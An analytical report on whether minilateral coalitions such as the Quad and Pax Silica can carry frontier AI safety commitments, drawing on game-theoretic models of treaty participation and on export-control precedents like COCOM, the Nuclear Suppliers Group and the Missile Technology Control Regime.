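# Whether Minilateral Technology Coalitions Can Carry Frontier AI Safety Commitments

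## What minilateral coalitions are and what frontier AI safety asks of states

A minilateral coalition is a group of roughly three to ten states that cooperate on a problem outside any universal organisation, usually without a treaty or secretariat. The best-known example is the Quad, in which Australia, India, Japan and the United States work together on maritime security, supply chains and technology. Governments have turned to such groups for matters that larger bodies handle slowly, now including semiconductors and artificial intelligence. It is much less clear whether small groups can carry safety commitments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety commitment is a promise by a state or developer to do or refrain from something specific in order to reduce severe risks from those models, such as their use in cyberattacks or in making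 biological weapons.

The journalist Moisés Naím popularised the word "minilateralism" in 2009, when he proposed bringing together, for each problem, the smallest number of countries that could make the largest difference to it. He suggested about twenty countries each for trade and climate change, but diplomats now use the word for much smaller groups.

In April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI models together. A bilateral deal like this ends if either side walks away, whereas three Quad members could in principle carry on without the fourth. A military alliance rests on a promise of mutual defence, such as Article 5 of NATO's treaty. The Quad has no such promise. Its leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026 and, as *Quad's Quiet Deterrence* (Mirza, 2026) noted, agreed on joint exercises for patrol aircraft without announcing a defence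 pact or an arms deal. Large plurilateral clubs have dozens of members and standing procedures. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods whose export each of them will control. They decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block an addition. Universal bodies such as the United Nations General Assembly, with 193 members, admit rivals as a matter of course.

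### The groupings

Seven groupings have taken on some part of the work on chips or AI.

| Grouping | Members | Founded | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quad | Australia, India, Japan, United States | 2007; revived 2017 | Joint statements; no treaty or secretariat |
| US-Japan-India | As named | December 2011 (first official dialogue) | Informal dialogue |
| US-Japan-South Korea | As named | August 2023 (Camp David summit) | Political declarations; small secretariat since November 2024 |
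| AUKUS | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | September 2021 | Joint statement; treaty on naval nuclear propulsion only |
| US-Japan-Netherlands on chip tools | As named | January 2023 | Unpublished understanding, which each applies through its own export law |
| Pax Silica | Ten signatories in November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | December 2025 | Non-binding founding declaration |
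| Network of AI safety institutes | Founding members: Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | November 2024 | Non-binding mission statement among government bodies |

Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, is at the upper edge of the definition. Its ten members in the table are those that the Times of Oman (2026), in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, listed as signatories of the text the coalition adopted on 15 November 2026. Spain's Elcano Royal Institute judged the coalition's earlier, founding declaration to be a non-binding statement of intent and a political signal, with no new set of policies behind it, according to Zhang Mengran (2026) in *正听*, a commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The commentary is hostile to the coalition, but on this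 point it reports a European think tank's view.

The United States belongs to every grouping in the table, so none of them can do much that Washington opposes. No grouping has a treaty on AI, and the only treaty listed, the AUKUS one, concerns submarine reactors.

### The vocabulary of frontier AI

The frontier moves every few months. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind, according to the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record, the next month's issue reported (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

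An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, especially in dangerous areas. In one described by Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, attack the Firefox browser. The model analyzed security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. AI safety institutes are government bodies that run such tests and develop methods for them. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

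GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. They can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model.

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Governments are interested in it because the chips are physical and few firms can make them. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain where so few firms or countries operate that they can deny others access. Compute controls are government limits or conditions on access to AI chips, the machines that make them, or cloud services that rent them out.

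The White House announced on 29 September 2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official US texts (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traced the order's definition to the existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. The definition therefore includes systems as ordinary as spam filters, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

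In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the four leaders used "Super Intelligence" throughout but added a footnote that in Australia, India and Japan the term "refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" The Quad's "Super Intelligence Accelerator" is therefore an AI programme, and the "SI supply chains" of Pax Silica are AI supply chains.

### What states would have to do

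To set common safety standards, states would first have to agree on which models to cover, and governments have already drawn that line in different places. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. States would then have to agree on what developers of the covered models must do: test them before release, protect the weights against theft, report serious incidents, and perhaps stop training or release at a set level of danger. Each government would also need the legal power to enforce these requirements. A state with no frontier developer can regulate what companies sell on its territory, which gives it some leverage if its market is large, but it cannot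 order a laboratory in California to halt a training run.

To share evaluations of a closed model before its release, institutes first need access to it, which requires the developer's consent or a law that compels it. Results from two institutes are then hard to compare unless both gave the model the same tools, number of attempts and budget, since a model that fails to break into a browser on $100 may succeed on $1,000. Detailed findings about hacking or pathogens are also dangerous in themselves, so the partners would need secure channels and staff cleared to use them. They would also have to agree on how to respond to a bad result. Otherwise, even if one institute found a serious danger and informed its partners, every government could still leave the matter to the developer.

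Coordinated compute controls would require every government with an important supplier on its soil to restrict the same products to the same destinations at about the same time. If the United States bars a machine and Japan does not, the buyer goes to Japan. Each government acts through its own export-licensing law, and each needs inspectors, because buyers can get around border controls by resale or by renting chips abroad. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a buyer's purchases grow at that pace, the latest year accounts for about three-fifths of everything it has ever bought, so a supplier that joins the controls a year late lets through more than the buyer acquired in all previous years combined.

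### Who holds what

American firms dominate AI chip design. Nvidia leads, followed by AMD, Broadcom and Google, which designs chips for its own use. The software used to lay out modern chips also comes mostly from American companies. China's main designer is Huawei. India has no comparable firm, though its government estimates that about a fifth of the world's chip-design engineers work there.

Fabrication is far more concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly on the island, though it now also runs a plant in Arizona. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are near its level, and China's SMIC is further behind. All of them depend on machines from a few countries. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms lead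 in several steps before and after printing, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in others.

AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory beside them, almost all of it made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Strengths in materials are more mixed. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chip printing and about half of the world's silicon wafers. China produces nearly all gallium and refines most rare earths worldwide, which gives Beijing a chokepoint of its own. Australia mines rare earths and other minerals.

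Most finished chips go to the United States, which has received 72% of global AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, by the count of Bogaart and colleagues. China has more influence as a market than its share of compute would suggest. Chinese customers accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024. A government that asks its firms to stop selling there is asking them to give up a lot of revenue.

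The frontier developers are American. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still led in the autumn of 2026. Britain has a partial claim because Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. Japan, India and Australia host no frontier developer, though Japan has Sakana AI and India has Sarvam AI, which are both well short of the frontier.

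No small grouping covers the whole AI supply chain. The Quad has the developers, the chip designers and Japan's machines and materials, but lacks Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The three-country arrangement on chip tools covers the machines and almost nothing else. Pax Silica comes closest, with South Korean memory chips and Gulf money and energy, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the San Francisco Declaration. Taiwan would be hard to add to the other groupings because none of their members recognises it as a state.

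### How far Chinese models trail

China is the largest holder outside all of these groups, and much depends on how far behind its developers are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap had looked smaller still at Kimi's launch in October, when *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

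Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI put the average distance between the best open-weight and the best closed models at four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. In cybersecurity, which matters more for safety than general ability does, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI's older comparison of all Chinese models with American ones, covering 2023 to 2025, found an average lag of seven months and a range of four to 14.

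The estimates differ partly because they count different things, and all of them leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Raschka points out that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true gap larger. The public figures still put a rough limit on how much time a coalition that excludes China can gain through restraint. If its members agree to hold back a dangerous capability, a Chinese developer may publish a comparable model about three to seven months after the first closed model reached it, which anyone could then download.

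## What makes a small group's commitment credible

The few months that a coalition might gain by holding back a dangerous capability are useful only if each member believes the others will hold back too. A commitment is credible when others would notice a breach and breaking the promise would leave the promisor worse off than keeping it. For a group of states, credibility depends on five tests.

1. The obligation is precise. Two officials who dislike each other should still agree on whether a state has broken it. Nobody can break a promise to "promote trustworthy AI", but a promise to test every model above a stated amount of training compute before release is easy to break.
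2. Others can observe compliance without taking the promisor's word for it.
3. The members are able to do what they promise, which for chip controls means having the licensing law and the inspectors.
4. A breach costs the state that commits it more than the state gains. Partners may withdraw something valuable, or a court at home may punish the firm responsible.
5. The members between them cover the actors who matter, so that outsiders cannot undo the effort.

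A vague obligation undermines most of the other conditions for credibility, since partners cannot observe or punish a breach that nobody can define. A group can do well on every other condition and still fail on coverage. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that under international law, states are expected to keep the treaties they sign but are not obliged to sign any.

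### The case for small numbers

The postwar institutions were designed to be open to nearly everyone. According to Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, the United States built them on opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which supporters thought gave the powerful too much leverage over the weak. In practice, Kahler argued, the great powers settled much of the substance among themselves, and the large institutions got things done through these small groups working inside them.

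The bolder claim is that the small group doesn't need the large body. In *Minilateralism*, Naím gave a different "magic number" of countries for each problem: 21 for nuclear proliferation, about a dozen for African poverty, and 19 for HIV/AIDS. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that the founders should admit any state willing to accept their rules. A reply on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), objected that the exchange had almost entirely ignored legality and normativity. Here, that means asking what authority a rule made by twenty states has over the other 170 or so.

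Naím's groups also differ from today's coalitions in membership. His 21 countries for proliferation include the recognised and de facto nuclear powers, and his 20 for climate are the top polluters, of which China is the largest. He chose countries by their weight in the problem, whether or not they got on with each other. His argument therefore supports small groups that include difficult states much more than it supports coalitions of friendly ones.

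Some outsiders to a coalition of friendly states would welcome its success but would rather not contribute, while others sell or build whatever the members have agreed to withhold.

### Four contributors among ten states

Barrett's model deals with outsiders who benefit without contributing. In a simple example, ten identical states each choose whether to contribute to a common good. For frontier AI, a contribution might be keeping a dangerous type of model off the market. A state that contributes gives up 10 units, and each of the ten states, including the contributor, gains 3. Each contribution therefore brings the group 30 units but leaves the contributor 7 worse off. Acting independently, all ten decline.

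In Barrett's model, any state may sign a treaty. The signatories jointly choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses alone. Barrett also assumes that signatories always keep their word, so the only question is whether a state joins. The payoffs then depend on how many states contribute.

| States contributing | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
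|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

Exactly four states contribute. If one left, the other three would each be contributing 10 to receive 9, so they would stop. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 2, so it stays. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 5 as a member. The total gain is 80, compared with 200 if all ten contributed.

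In general, the number of contributors is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit, here 10 divided by 3, which gives four. The model doesn't determine which four states contribute. Each of the ten would rather be among the six that collect 12 without contributing, so states negotiating such a treaty are partly competing to stay out of it. The fourth member stays in because it knows the others would stop contributing if it left. Governments can write that threat into the treaty with a clause that brings it into effect only once a minimum number of states have ratified it.

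Barrett gets the same answer when the game repeats and states are free to cheat. Suppose all ten contribute and one of them skips a round. To punish it, the other nine stop contributing for a round while the offender contributes alone to make amends, which gives each of the nine a payoff of 3. Forgiving the offender at once would give each of them 20. The offender knows they will forgive, so the threat deters nobody. In a world of only four states, punishing gives each of the others 3 and forgiving gives them 2, so the threat is credible. With five states, forgiving is already the better choice.

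When each contribution is worth more, the treaty achieves a smaller share of the potential gain. If each contribution brought 6 to every state instead of 3, two contributors would be enough to make contributing worthwhile for them, and the treaty would stop at two. The total gain would be 100 out of a possible 500, or one-fifth, compared with two-fifths in the first example. Barrett's general result is that treaties can hold many members when the gains from cooperation are small, but few when they are large. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), an earlier article, used two other models and also found that agreements improve little on no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

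Barrett admits that the model is crude. Its assumption that all states are alike fits AI poorly, because one country hosts nearly all the frontier developers. A state that gained more than 10 from its own contribution would make it with or without a treaty. Still, the ten states in the model lose three-fifths of what they could have had even though they all keep their promises.

### A penalty for staying out

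If staying out is too attractive, members can make it less so. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from the same problem, which it calls the "small coalition paradox", and proposes a club, meaning a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something that has the character of a public good. A club lasts if every member gains after paying its dues, if members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and if nobody wants to leave. The penalty has to come from outside the activity the club was set up to support. For example, a country that refuses to protect whales might face a duty on its exports of related products.

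In the ten-state example, joining lowers a state's payoff by 7, however many others have joined. A penalty of 8 on every outsider therefore makes joining the better choice. With four members in place, an outsider gets 12 minus 8, which is 4, but would get 5 as a member. Joining is better by the same margin at every membership level, so all ten states join, the total payoff reaches 200, and no state incurs the penalty.

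Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of 15 regions, in which club members put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one run, the club requires a carbon price of $25 a ton, the other rich countries are members, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but with a 4% tariff it would gain $44.1 billion by joining. Across 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, no region joined when the tariff was zero. But at a carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. At middling tariffs, the $100 club achieved a lower average world carbon price than the $50 club, because so few countries joined that their tariffs did little harm to non-members.

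An AI coalition would find Nordhaus's tariff threat hard to copy. He relies on the fact that a small tariff benefits the country that levies it, which makes the threat believable. Most other sanctions also hurt the sender. Refusing to sell chips or chip-making machines, for example, costs Dutch and Japanese toolmakers revenue. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid it. China, however, can retaliate by restricting gallium and rare earths. Even for climate agreements, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that potent trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. Denying outsiders chips or cloud access could plausibly move a country that wants American technology and has no substitute, but it will do less to a rival that is building its own.

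### What each function predicts

Barrett's ten states face only one sort of problem, and the work that governments want from AI coalitions involves several.

Common safety standards are mostly a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. If the American and Japanese institutes accept the same test, a developer runs it once, and neither institute gains by changing its version alone. Game theory predicts an initial dispute over whose test to adopt, then little cheating and little need for penalties. It also predicts that outsiders will adopt the standard if they want to sell to the members. This holds only while the standard costs developers little. Once it requires a developer to delay a profitable model, each government does better if other countries' firms comply and its own do not.

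Shared evaluations are a club good, because members can keep the results from outsiders and one member's use of a result leaves it intact for the rest. This solves much of the enforcement problem, since partners can stop sending results to a member that sends none back. Sharing also risks leaks. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous finding in any year, a group of four has about an 8% chance that someone does, and a group of ten about 18%. Members will therefore probably share results in small circles, and the most sensitive results in the smallest. Finding a danger takes only one competent institute, which makes it what economists call a best-shot problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports that theory and laboratory experiments agreed that people free-ride most in problems of this type. The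 smaller institutes will be tempted to leave the expensive testing to the largest.

Compute controls are a weakest-link problem, which Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined as one in which the smallest individual contribution sets the amount that everyone gets. The standard example is a low island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines how badly everyone is flooded. For chips and the machines that make them, the lowest stretch is whichever supplier still sells, including any supplier outside the coalition with a good substitute. Harrison and Hirshleifer found free-riding least common in weakest-link problems, because anyone who contributes too little also harms themselves. The finding applies to chips only where the suppliers care about the result to a similar degree. Otherwise, the least interested supplier sets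 the level, and we should expect the others to spend their effort on raising it, by pressure or by payment. Partial controls do still slow a buyer down, so the real case is a milder, "weaker-link" problem. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) proves that self-enforcing arrangements exist for such goods that leave everyone better off.

Restraint in development, meaning an agreement not to train or release certain models, poses the same free-rider problem as the ten-state example, except that one of the outsiders is a rival. The rival benefits from the members' caution and uses the time to catch up. Suppose each member counts a fifth of the rival's benefit of 12 as its own loss. That loss is 2.4, which is more than the member's gain of 2. The four would then need a fifth contributor to make restraint worthwhile, and a fifth country with frontier models to restrain is hard to find. Any restraint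 is therefore likely to be brief and conditional on what the rival does.

### COCOM and the Toshiba-Kongsberg breach

Three older groups that tried to keep dangerous technology from spreading each began with seven states. They are a closer precedent for compute controls than for shared testing. One reason to coordinate export controls is to close off other sources of the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives another from the reasoning in Congress, which is to keep a country's own firms from losing sales to competitors under looser controls.

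The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in January 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It had 15 members by 1953. Its obligations were precise. Members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses, and described each item by its technical specifications. The legal basis was thin. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, expresses doubt that a written founding agreement ever existed. COCOM had no treaty or enforcement power, and it decided by unanimity.

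American aid initially held together CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in US aid and did $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe, so a threat to cut off the aid was credible. The Battle Act, a US law of the time, provided for such a cutoff, though Washington never used it. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976, and the value of the exceptions that members granted one another rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half of the requests for exceptions came from the United States, despite its reputation for strictness.

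In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a panel of the US National Academies judged COCOM in the mid-1980s to be "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Members interpreted the same technical limits differently, and few of them checked what buyers did with the goods. The panel thought the system was weakest at monitoring exports to third countries, from which goods could reach the Soviet Union.

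The best-known breach of COCOM's rules involved exports that two member governments had approved. COCOM barred the sale to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold a Soviet trading body four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million, and in 1983 it supplied four five-axis machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls. The machines could cut smoother, and therefore quieter, submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how both companies got export approval by telling their governments that the goods were of a lower specification. Accounts differ on whether a disgruntled employee of a Japanese trading firm or the US Department of Defense exposed the deal.

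Japan took about a year to admit the Toshiba violation. According to the chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an analyst's personal account, American officials raised the matter in the first half of 1986 and Tokyo denied it. In December they presented better intelligence, which Tokyo rejected based on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the Americans announced their evidence at a COCOM meeting in Paris. Norway soon opened a serious investigation, but Japan admitted the violation only between May and July, after the American press and Congress had taken up the story. COCOM had no inspectors, so for most of that time the Japanese government relied mainly on Toshiba for information.

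National governments, rather than COCOM, then imposed the punishment. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, several times the price of the machines. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only over parts and software sent later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Congress added American sanctions in August 1988. According to US talking points from September 1987, later declassified by the CIA (1987), neither Japan nor Norway had had legal penalties to match the offence, and both had since strengthened their laws.

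The two firms were not unusual. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, recounts that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviets dangerous equipment, and that those governments found more offences once they looked. By 1991 the National Academies, in *Finding Common Ground*, saw support for controls on dual-use goods eroding, and the members dissolved COCOM in March 1994. COCOM had precise rules and good coverage, since few advanced suppliers were outside it and the two most important, Sweden and Switzerland, cooperated informally. But it was poor at observing breaches, and a breach brought heavy penalties only after an ally with a large market had made it public.

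### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by meeting in London the next year. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, the group's seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The group could include France, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could also include the Soviet Union because neither superpower gained from more states having nuclear weapons, and the rules did not touch their own arsenals.

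Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on guidelines and apply them through their own export laws. One list covers nuclear material and equipment, whose sale "triggers" a requirement that the buyer accept international inspection. The other covers dual-use goods. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the buyer's plant, so nobody has to trust the seller's paperwork. COCOM had no such inspections. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, calls the guidelines the recognised global standard. The group now has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), including China, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes strict national controls in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010).

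Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group face almost no penalty for breaking its rules. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel for India's Tarapur reactors although nearly all the other members had objected, and it remained a member in good standing. China later built more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, new members need the consent of all existing members, so any one government can keep a candidate out. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around the group's controls by having centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was not a member, and selling them to Libya.

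The group has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the treaty and American pressure. The precedent suggests that AI rivals can agree to keep a capability from third parties while still competing over it themselves, but a joint limit on their own programmes would be a much more demanding commitment.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

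In April 1987, the seven leading industrial democracies (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common rules on exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its main rule is unusually clear, with a presumption that members will refuse to export any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. They decide case by case on components and dual-use equipment, and tell each other about refusals so that one member does not sell what another has refused. The regime now has 35 members, but it has no treaty, inspectors or penalties of its own.

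The Missile Technology Control Regime succeeded mostly where suppliers' refusals combined with direct American pressure. In the early 1990s, for example, Argentina gave up the Condor II, a ballistic missile it had been developing with Egypt and Iraq. Much of the penalty for breaches has also come from the United States, which passed a law in 1990 to sanction foreign companies that trade in the controlled items.

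The regime failed to stop North Korea, a supplier that nobody could recruit. It copied the Soviet Scud missile, developed a longer-range version, and sold missiles or the technology for them to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. North Korea wanted the money, had no stake in the regime's success, and was already under so many sanctions that new ones did little to deter it. China, which was also outside the regime, promised in the 1990s to observe the main limits but still helped Pakistan's missile programme. It applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

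Precise wording has not stopped members from reinterpreting the rules either. In July 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. By then China was selling armed drones to Middle Eastern buyers that the United States had turned away, and American manufacturers wanted those sales.

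## What the Quad has delivered on critical technology

The Quad has mostly tried to supply technology, chiefly to small Indo-Pacific states that might otherwise buy Chinese equipment, whereas governments set up COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime to withhold it. The Quad has made no specific promise about frontier AI safety, so the best evidence of how it would treat one is its record on the technology promises it has made since 2021.

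### From one working group to a long agenda

In March 2021 the leaders of the four countries held their first summit, by video, and set up a working group on critical and emerging technology. They had few existing institutions to build on. According to *Quad* (2026), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, officials from the four met in 2007 and then not again until 2017, and foreign ministers began meeting only in 2019. In September 2021 the leaders adopted principles on the design and use of technology and announced an initiative to map semiconductor supply chains.

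The agenda then grew quickly. At Tokyo in May 2022 the leaders announced a memorandum on mobile network suppliers, an investors network, a cybersecurity partnership and a network for sharing information on technical standards. A few weeks later, *The Future of the Quad’s Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance* (2022), published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by two analysts from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), praised the Quad's flexibility but warned that "moving from statements to coordinated and collective action is no easy task". The members had different laws on data sharing, India was reluctant to join sanctions on Russia, and all four had large economic ties with China. At Hiroshima in May 2023 the leaders added more programmes, including a mobile network for Palau.

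Here is how the main technology programmes stood in late 2026.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open RAN in Palau | May 2023 | About $20 million pledged | Palau's operator chose three suppliers, February 2026 |
| Quad Investors Network | May 2022 | No fund of its own | Forums and introductions; partial credit for one $650 million plant |
| AI-ENGAGE farm research | 2023 | Over $6 million awarded | Six projects |
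| Semiconductor supply chains | September 2021 | No figure in the 2026 texts | A memorandum; a new search for chokepoints, announced October 2026 |
| Undersea cables | May 2023 | National contributions | Technical centre in Australia; support for Pacific cables |
| AI accelerator | October 2026 | Part of an intended $85 million or more | Leaders endorsed it, November 2026 |

### A mobile network for Palau

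A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, radios and signal-processing equipment that link phones to a mobile operator's central computers. One company usually supplies all of it, because parts from different manufacturers don't work properly together. Under Open RAN, manufacturers build to shared specifications, so an operator can buy radios from one firm and software from another. The Quad governments like Open RAN because it could give small countries an alternative to the Chinese vendors Huawei and ZTE.

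Much of the early work was discussion and research. The Quad ran an online workshop on test laboratories and produced a security report, which concluded that operators can make Open RAN as secure as a traditional network, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. At Hiroshima the leaders chose Palau, a Pacific island state of about 18,000 people, for the region's first Open RAN deployment. The US State Department signed a technical assistance grant with Palau, and in February 2026 the national telecoms company announced that it had picked three American suppliers. According to *Quad supports first open-run deployment in the Pacific*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI, the four governments have pledged about $20 million between them, which is roughly $1,100 for each resident.

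Suppliers were chosen 33 months after the leaders' announcement, and construction had not begun when ANI reported. Some of the delay was probably beyond the Quad's control, since another country's company had to make the purchase. Even so, 33 months is more than four times the longest current estimate of how far open-weight AI models trail closed ones. A safety measure that took as long would arrive several generations after the models it was meant for.

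Palau is still the Quad's strongest example in technology. The leaders named a place and a type of equipment, the money is public, and Palau had asked for better connectivity. The project does less to diversify suppliers than Open RAN theory would suggest, since all three firms come from one country. ANI also described it partly as a way to promote American technology abroad.

### Investors and researchers

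The Quad Investors Network, launched in May 2023, introduces investors, companies and officials to one another in ten sectors, including semiconductors and clean energy, but has no money to invest. In early 2024, a commentary from the United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, reviewed the network's first months. The network had started a quantum information centre, held an investment dialogue at the White House and announced plans for quantum training with the Australian company Q-CTRL. It had also received credit for an "instrumental" part in a decision by India's Epsilon Advanced Materials to put $650 million into a battery plant in North Carolina. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Epsilon would have built the plant anyway. The commentary rightly proposed judging the network by whether it brings about partnerships "that would not otherwise have occurred", and found that it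 needed many more of them.

Two years later the network seemed to be drifting. In February 2026 the same centre hosted 35 officials, academics and business people from the four countries, with support from Australia's foreign ministry. The requests that the centre recorded in *Meeting the moment* (2026) included renewed government support for the network. The network does not appear in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), which the four ministers issued in Delhi that May, or in the leaders' Manila press release in November. In Manila the leaders instead announced an "inaugural" Quad Business Leaders' Forum for early 2027, although governments, technology companies and investors had already held the inaugural Quad Technology Business and Investment Forum in Sydney in December 2022.

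AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture) is the Quad's research programme on AI. Researchers from the four countries use AI, robotics and sensors to develop tools that help farmers raise yields and control pests. The Quad announced the programme in 2023, and at the Wilmington summit in September 2024 the leaders offered more than $7.5 million in funding opportunities. By May 2026 the four had announced awards of over $6 million to six international projects, or about $1 million each on average, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) on the Delhi meeting. The programme funds joint research, but because that research is on agriculture, it gives the four countries no practice in testing dangerous models together.

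Joint research matters beyond farming, because institutes that have never worked together will find it harder to share sensitive test results. CSET's *Summary of Quad AI* compared the four countries' AI investments and their AI papers from 2010 to 2020. American co-authors appeared on 22% of India's internationally co-authored papers and on 19% of both Australia's and Japan's. The rates among Australia, India and Japan were below 4%. The United States was also the largest foreign investor in AI companies in all three countries, which invested little in one another's.

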